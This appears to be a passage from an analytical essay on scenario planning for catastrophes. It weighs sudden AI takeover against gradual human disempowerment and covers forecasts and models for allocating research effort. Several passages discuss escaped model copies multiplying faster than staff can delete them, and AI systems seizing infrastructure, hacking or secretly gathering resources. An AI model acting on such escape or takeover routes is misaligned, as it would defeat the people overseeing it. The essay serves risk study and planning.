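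The Council had reasons for this imbalance. It left out events if it thought the country already had well-tested responses to them, or if they needed only part of the response to another scenario. It excluded industrial accidents and floods, the country's most frequent natural disaster. Officials at the Department of Homeland Security told GAO that they worried less about natural disasters because they had far more experience and data. They also looked at consequences instead of probabilities, since the probability of a terrorist attack was so uncertain.

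The Council concentrated on disasters that it thought existing plans could not handle. Scenario discovery follows a similar principle, but the analyst tests the plan in every future before setting any aside. Planners who drop a scenario because they believe they are ready for it may never find out that they are wrong.

Federal officials turned the 15 scenarios into more than 1,600 tasks, picked out about 300 critical ones, and grouped those into capabilities. Mengesha and colleagues say that the many terrorist attacks among the scenarios skewed the list of capabilities. This may be too strong, because GAO found that most of the capabilities applied to all kinds of emergency. Evacuating a city, for example, is useful after a chemical attack or before a storm. There is better evidence that spending was skewed. State officials and emergency workers told GAO that federal grants focused too heavily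 on terrorism, and that they wanted equipment they could also use in more common emergencies. The department said it had made the grants more flexible for 2005.

GAO released its report on 10 August 2005, and Hurricane Katrina struck the Gulf Coast 19 days later. Nextgov's *First responders criticize fed priorities* (2005) predicted that people would argue for years about whether the department's policies had helped or hindered the response. Planners had included a major hurricane among the 15 scenarios, but including a disaster in a scenario set does not ensure that anyone has prepared for it properly.

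According to Mengesha and colleagues, pandemic influenza was at the top of the UK's risk register from 2008 to 2020, but the response to COVID-19 was ineffective because planners had not anticipated how far the disease would spread through people without symptoms. That is a sweeping conclusion to draw from one feature of the disease, since governments also differed in how quickly they acted and how much hospital capacity they had. But the example fits their finding about variation within a type of disaster. British planners had chosen the right type, and adding more types to the register would not have corrected their assumptions about how a pandemic spreads.

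A simple calculation shows how they could have looked for such a weakness. Imagine a plan, not the UK's actual one, that relies on isolating people once they have symptoms. Without the plan, each infected person infects 2.5 others. Isolation prevents 80 percent of the infections that would happen after symptoms appear, and none of those that happen without symptoms. If s is the share of infections that happen without symptoms, each person infects

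2.5 × [s + 0.2 × (1 − s)]

others. When s is 10 percent, the result is 0.7 and the outbreak shrinks. When s is 50 percent, it is 1.5 and the outbreak grows. The plan fails whenever s is above 25 percent. A planner can find that limit without knowing which disease will come next, and can then ask whether a plausible disease might exceed it.

People planning for AI catastrophes can do similar calculations for parts of a plan, even without a model of the whole catastrophe. A company that plans to find and delete every copy of an escaped AI model can work out how fast the copies would have to multiply for its staff to fall behind. If the staff can delete 200 copies a day and each copy makes one more every day, they can delete 100 copies on the first day but will never catch up once there are more than 400. The company can then run exercises to see whether it would notice the escape before that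 point.

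## How much weight sudden takeover should get

A company that knows how many escaped copies of a model its staff could delete still has to decide how much to spend on that danger. Having a varied set of scenarios doesn't determine the amount, because a planner could write nine scenarios about other catastrophes and one about takeover and still have good reasons to spend most of the budget on takeover.

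### The case for putting takeover first

There is a strong case for giving sudden takeover extra attention because it could kill everyone or leave people permanently without control, and no later success could make up for either.

A sudden takeover may also leave no time to correct mistakes. Suppose, for illustration, that any one defence has a 40 percent chance of working. With three independent attempts, the chance that at least one works rises to 78 percent. A government that sees wages fall can try one tax and then another, but people probably couldn't try again once an AI system controlled the power grid and the army. A fast rise in AI's abilities makes such a takeover more likely, because a system could gain a decisive advantage before its developers had tested it properly.

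Severity gives less reason to prioritize sudden takeover than it might seem, because gradual disempowerment may not be milder. Kulveit and colleagues think it would also be global and permanent, and could plausibly end in extinction, because keeping people alive and well takes a lot of land and energy that AI systems might use for something else. Timing is a better reason. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, reports that Paul Christiano, whose essay *What Failure Looks Like* described both a gradual and a sudden failure, now sees a potential AI takeover within 6 to 12 months. Christiano wants a pause until alignment and security are in much better shape. If he is right about the timing, researchers could reasonably work on takeover now and turn to gradual decline later.

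But some of the work on gradual decline may need to start now. Kulveit and colleagues expect firms and individuals to stop investing in human skills as soon as they think AI will take over a task, which makes the change harder to reverse before it has happened. Early choices about technology can also last a long time. Jedlička's example is Britain's Gauge Act of 1846, which settled a dispute between railway companies over track width. Laws about what AI systems may own or decide could be similarly hard to undo once industries depend on them.

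### What the 2026 forecasts add

The most important new evidence about speed comes from a METR study of Anthropic. 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), an article on a Chinese news site, reports that METR spent 11 weeks examining the company's internal data and interviewing its staff. A combined score on many tests had been rising by about 15 points a year, but since October 2025 it has risen by about 29, or 1.9 times as fast (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Under other assumptions about how hard the test questions are, that ratio ranges from 1.1 to 2.9. METR concluded that growth in computing power did not explain the change, but the public version of its report leaves out the evidence for this. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80 percent of the current acceleration.

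The AI Futures Project, the group behind AI 2027, changed its forecasts within days. If progress is 1.9 times as fast as before and AI accounts for 80 percent of the extra 0.9, then AI alone has multiplied the speed by about 1.7. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) put that five months ahead of the AI 2027 scenario in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. Assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown, they now all expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027. This is roughly the point where a company would rather rely on AI alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. Before the update, even the member with the earliest forecast gave it only a 50 percent chance of arriving before 2029. They also give a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

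This forecast depends heavily on one estimate. With METR's lowest figure of 1.1, the same arithmetic gives a speed-up from AI of only 1.08. The group's assessments have also moved quickly. In February, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) put measured progress at about 65 percent of the pace in AI 2027, and by July the group had raised this to about 75 percent. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reported that the group's timelines had hardly changed. The February and July comparisons measured how fast test results and similar numbers were growing, while the November one measured how much AI was speeding up research, so they don't contradict one another. Forecasters should change their minds on good evidence, but a planner who rebuilt a whole programme around the November forecast could easily have to rebuild it again.

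The forecast is about when AI could replace researchers. It doesn't show whether such AI would seek power, whether its developers would notice, or whether it would succeed. *AI 2027* itself (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this gap by reaching both a "race" ending and a more hopeful "slowdown" ending from roughly the same premises.

Evidence about the speed of AI progress should change people's estimates of takeover by different amounts, depending on what they already believe. As an invented example, suppose one person puts the chance of takeover at 20 percent if progress is fast and 4 percent if it is slow, while another puts it at 2 percent and 1 percent. If new evidence raises the chance of fast progress from 30 to 70 percent, the first person's estimate of takeover rises from about 9 to 15 percent, and the second's from 1.3 to 1.7 percent. Their estimates would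 still differ by a factor of about nine, even if they agreed completely about METR's data.

Fast progress could also make other catastrophes more likely. A government that feared a rival was months from superintelligence might attack the rival's data centres, and a small group with obedient AI researchers might seize a state. If fast progress doubled the probability of every type of catastrophe, takeover's share of the total would stay the same.

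### How people could lose influence without a takeover

Kulveit and colleagues argue that institutions keep working for people partly because people steer them deliberately, by voting, striking, or choosing what to buy, and partly because institutions depend on people. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers and soldiers. In their view, AI threatens this dependence, and without it, deliberate steering would lose most of its effect.

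The economy is the clearest case. In the United States, pay for labour has been around 60 percent of the economy for over a century, and consumer spending is around 70 percent. Training a human expert takes years, while copying an AI system takes only computing power. Employers also pay taxes on wages and follow safety rules that have few equivalents for AI. Both differences add to the pressure on firms to replace people. In one simplified model, wages rise at first and then collapse before automation is complete, so workers could feel safest shortly before they lose their bargaining power. People might remain rich through welfare payments or shares while the economy increasingly served AI systems. In a worse outcome, AI systems would outbid people for land and energy.

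In culture, the argument is that harmful ideas have always needed living followers, so an ideology that ruined the communities that adopted it tended to disappear with them. AI systems that write, recommend and read could keep such an ideology going without human followers, and could develop new versions faster than people learn to resist them. The best example so far is a small one from early 2023, when Microsoft's Bing chatbot developed an emotionally volatile persona called Sydney. Users' posts and news stories about Sydney became part of later training data, and a model from Meta could then fall into the same persona after a few lines of prompting. This shows that a pattern can spread from one AI system to another, but people did much of the spreading, and Sydney did little harm.

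Governments depend on people for money, force and administration. Kulveit and colleagues compare a state that lives on AI profits to one that lives on oil and can therefore ignore its citizens. Soldiers and police officers sometimes refuse to fire on a crowd, but an automated force might obey the order. If AI systems also drafted and interpreted the laws, citizens might need AI to understand their own rights. Norway is an exception among oil states, but it was a stable democracy before it found oil, which suggests that institutions can survive a government depending less on taxpayers if they are already strong.

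Repairing one system can weaken another. Suppose a government taxes AI companies and gives the money to people who have lost their jobs. That protects their incomes, but citizens who once funded the state now depend on its payments, which shifts power from them to the state. This is the strongest part of the argument because it applies even to a government that sees the problem and means well. The argument as a whole is still theoretical, and Kulveit and colleagues don't estimate how likely the outcome is.

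In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan give a different reason to look beyond takeover. They accept that AI is transformative and will keep improving quickly, but expect its effects to come only as fast as people and organizations change. They call society's resilience the most neglected defence against AI risks. If they are right, doubling an AI's test scores won't double the speed at which courts or hospitals change, and people will have more time to correct mistakes. Slow scenarios would then be more relevant, but also easier to prevent.

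Someone worried about takeover can reply that a hostile AI would not wait for institutions such as hospitals to approve its use. Slow institutions are good protection against an AI system that needs them to adopt it before it can gain power, but much less useful against one that can gain power by breaking into computers or controlling the research of the company that built it.

### Would people let it happen?

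Jedlička complains that the gradual accounts leave out meaningful opposition, and expects people to fight back. English textile workers smashed power looms in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers destroyed threshing machines in the 1830s. In 2023 American screenwriters went on strike partly to win rules on the use of AI. Many of the workers whom AI threatens are highly skilled, which may help them organize. People who feel that a machine is limiting their freedom may resist it for that reason alone, while others grow attached to AI companions or depend on AI companies for their living. Jedlička imagines these groups becoming rival political blocs.

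Countries would also move at different speeds. The European Union has stronger protections for workers, and the Chinese Communist Party can restrict how companies use AI. Jedlička therefore doubts that people everywhere would lose power at the same time. People might even react before the technology arrives. Jedlička calls this a "social singularity", in which the expectation of superhuman AI causes a political upheaval large enough to change how companies and governments develop it.

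The best reply is that people need leverage to resist, and they would be losing it. A strike works if the employer needs the strikers, and a revolution often depends on soldiers changing sides. The machine-breakers lived in an economy that could not run without human labour, and by Jedlička's own account their direct impact was often short-lived. Differences between countries don't guarantee safety either. A country that restricts AI could fall behind its rivals in wealth and weapons, then face pressure to catch up.

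This reply is most convincing about resistance that starts late. Today's workers and voters still have plenty of leverage, so the outcome depends partly on whether they act before losing it. Kulveit and colleagues give good reasons to think people might notice the problem and still fail to stop it, but they don't show that failure is inevitable. Their claim that disempowerment would be global looks especially doubtful, because a few successful holdouts would make it false.

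Jedlička's historical examples show that resistance is likely, but they are weak evidence of whether it would succeed, and Jedlička presents them mainly as aids to thinking. Jedlička describes strikes, revolts and possibly war instead of a smooth decline, and explicitly allows for attempted AI takeovers. A planner who accepts this critique should move some weight from quiet powerlessness to violent conflict over AI, which few of the well-known threat models describe.

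### Shared and separate safeguards

How planners divide their attention between the two kinds of catastrophe matters much more if each needs different safeguards. Kulveit and colleagues think the overlap between safeguards is limited. Preventing takeover means making sure AI systems do what their developers intend. But people could lose influence even if every AI system followed its instructions perfectly, because the instructions would come from firms and governments under pressure to replace people with AI.

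The effects in this table are rough judgements, not results from a study.

| Measure | Effect on sudden takeover | Effect on gradual loss of control |
|---|---|---|
| Pausing the development of stronger models | Helps while the pause lasts | Helps somewhat, but firms can keep replacing people with existing models |
| Testing models for hidden goals | Helps | Little effect, since the decline needs no hidden goals |
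| Requiring people to make certain decisions | May slow a takeover | Helps directly |
| Measuring how much money AI systems spend without supervision | May expose a system that is gathering resources | Gives early warning |
| Taxing AI to support people without wages | No direct effect | Protects incomes but makes people depend on the state |

A pause, limits on what AI may decide, and better measurement would help with both, so people who disagree about takeover could still support them.

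Some safeguards could work against each other. Kulveit and colleagues point out that AI officials would appeal to governments because, if successfully controlled, they would not take bribes or build their own power bases. Research that made AI reliably obedient would therefore reduce the danger of takeover, but it would also remove one of the best reasons not to hand more work to AI. This is a reason to prepare for what happens if the research succeeds, though not an argument against doing it.

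### Dividing the effort

Even if takeover is the worst danger, it doesn't follow that everyone should work on it. The first researchers to study a problem usually find the easiest improvements, and later ones find less. Suppose that returns are logarithmic, so going from 10 researchers to 20 does as much good as going from 100 to 200. Let Lᵢ be the expected loss from one type of catastrophe, eᵢ the effort that goes into preventing it, and E the total effort available. The best division then follows in three lines:

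1. Choose the efforts to maximize Σ Lᵢ ln(eᵢ), with Σ eᵢ = E.
2. At the best division, moving an hour between types gains nothing, so Lᵢ ÷ eᵢ equals the same number, λ, for every type.
3. Then eᵢ = Lᵢ ÷ λ, and adding up the types gives λ = ΣLᵢ ÷ E, so eᵢ ÷ E = Lᵢ ÷ ΣLᵢ.

Each type's share of the effort should equal its share of expected loss. In the invented example with four types of catastrophe, takeover was ten times as bad as the others, so it would get 53 percent of the effort. Even if it were a hundred times as bad, the other three would get 8 percent between them.

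The ratio in the second line also shows where the next researcher should work. In the same example, takeover had 100 units of expected loss and 60 percent of the attention, a ratio of about 1.7. War over AI had 20 units and 5 percent, a ratio of 4. If attention is a fair measure of effort, another hour spent on war would do more than twice as much good as another hour spent on takeover, even though takeover has the larger expected loss.

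The answer changes a good deal if returns diminish at a different rate.

| How returns diminish (same invented example) | Best share for takeover |
|---|---|
| Slowly: the benefit grows with the square root of effort | 78% |
| Logarithmically | 53% |
| Quickly: doubling the effort halves the remaining loss | 38% |

Nobody has measured which row is closest for AI catastrophes. The rule also assumes that all four problems are equally easy to make progress on. If effort against takeover did half as much good as the same effort elsewhere, takeover's best share in the logarithmic case would drop from 53 to 36 percent. Concentrating on one problem can be justified when safeguards are useless until they are finished, since four half-built shutdown systems may stop nothing. When one project helps against several catastrophes, planners should count all its benefits instead of assigning it to a single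 type.

The formula also rules out exclusive attention partly by assumption, because the logarithm of zero is minus infinity, which makes ignoring any of the four types infinitely bad. It is more realistic to assume that people outside the field do some useful work anyway, say the work of ten researchers on each type. If the field itself has only 20 researchers, the best division then puts about 19 on takeover, one on deliberate misuse and none on the other two. If it has 1,000, takeover gets 54 percent and every type gets at least 99 people. Near-exclusive attention can therefore make sense for a tiny field, or for a single team if others cover the rest, but it is much harder to justify for a large field as a whole.

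Calling the loss from takeover infinite, so that it matters however unlikely it is, would still not justify giving it all the effort, because the same argument applies to other threats. Gradual disempowerment, an engineered plague and a nuclear war over AI could each conceivably end in extinction, and infinite losses can't be ranked by multiplying them by their probabilities. Carpenter and colleagues also warn against this kind of reasoning, in which a single imagined disaster outweighs every possible benefit of AI.

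### Storytellers and underwriters

The rule for dividing effort needs an expected loss for every type of catastrophe. Carpenter and colleagues' plan, which they call dark speculation, would produce these numbers. One team invents stories of catastrophes, and a team of underwriters, who price risks for insurers, estimates the expected loss from each. An agency then adds the result to a running total, publishes it and orders another story. Carpenter and colleagues sort events into those that nobody has imagined, those that somebody has imagined but that haven't happened, and those that people have observed. Each story moves an event from the first group to the second.

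Analysts who rely on past events can underestimate the expected loss from AI disasters. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a particular disaster has a 1 percent chance of happening each year and would cost $500 billion, for an expected loss of $5 billion a year. If these analysts have only a 20 percent chance of thinking of it, they will on average count $1 billion of that loss and miss $4 billion.

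Carpenter and colleagues prefer rich, detailed stories, partly because the details can reveal a point where someone could have prevented the disaster. Their mathematical model also assumes that longer stories give more precise estimates, which nobody tested. It assumes, too, that the underwriters' errors about losses average out to zero. But the doctors overestimated the probability of two-step events in their own fields, which suggests that errors about probability might not average out.

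Detail is more useful for estimating losses than for estimating probabilities. In the Atlanta car-bomb exercise, the government asked insurers to estimate the damage, but not how likely the attack was. The probability of a bomb at that exact corner and time is close to zero, so the story has to represent a wider class of attacks. Underwriters could therefore estimate the probability of the class before reading any story, then use several different stories to estimate the average loss.

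Carpenter and colleagues consider the danger of exaggerated stories and answer that independent underwriters can assign a frightening story a very low probability. In their model, this works if underwriters grow more sceptical as stories become more extreme. Insurers with long experience may well do so, but they have no experience of AI takeover.

The method also favours sudden events by design, because its model divides risk into slow changes and sudden jumps, and writers invent stories only for the jumps. However many stories they wrote, the estimate would leave out most of the decline that Kulveit and colleagues describe. Carpenter and colleagues acknowledge that writers may favour overly dramatic or familiar events, but argue that biased speculation is still better than none as long as it generates new scenarios. That is true for finding dangers, but it doesn't necessarily hold for estimating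 how likely they are. Ten versions of one takeover, each given a 1 percent probability, could add up to 10 percent even if they are really the same event.

### Putting numbers on disagreement

The experts at the 2026 workshop on risk modelling were cautious about numbers like these. Jackson and colleagues report that researchers have few methods for assigning probabilities to catastrophic AI scenarios or systematically comparing their importance. Tests can show that a model has an ability, but not how likely anyone is to use it. Incident records rarely show how much AI contributed. Experts can fill the gaps, but they struggle without data. Some researchers now ask language models to make estimates in the experts' place, which is inexpensive but somewhat circular when the risk comes from language models themselves.

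Adding detail to a model doesn't necessarily make its estimate more accurate. A model with five uncertain quantities has 10 pairs that might be related, and one with ten has 45. Most modellers assume that the quantities are independent, although an AI system that is good at one step of an attack is probably good at the others. Suppose an attack has five steps, each with a 50 percent chance of success. The whole attack has a 3 percent chance of success if the steps are independent, but a 50 percent chance if a system that can do one step can always do the rest. Multiplying probabilities is a good check on an exciting story, but only if each probability takes the earlier steps into account. Otherwise a sceptic can make takeover look far less likely than it is.

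Many participants favoured using several models with different assumptions and checking whether they support the same decision. In the four-type example, one planner might think takeover is three times as bad as the other catastrophes and deserves 25 percent of the effort, while another might think it is ten times as bad and deserves 53 percent. Both would still put the next hour into war over AI, as would anyone who thinks takeover is less than 24 times as bad. The planners only need to agree on whether takeover is more than 24 times as bad, because above that the next hour should go to takeover.

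If a planner finds these estimates too speculative and weights every scenario equally instead, the choice of scenarios determines the weights. Seven of the twelve well-known threat models describe a sudden catastrophe that AI systems bring about on purpose, so equal weighting gives that type 58 percent of the total. In the morphological example, only eight of the 96 consistent combinations of features are of that type, so equal weighting gives it 8 percent. Switching from the first set to the second would cut takeover's weight by a factor of seven, even though the planner had learned nothing new about AI. Critics can at least argue with an explicit range, such as 20 to 60 percent.
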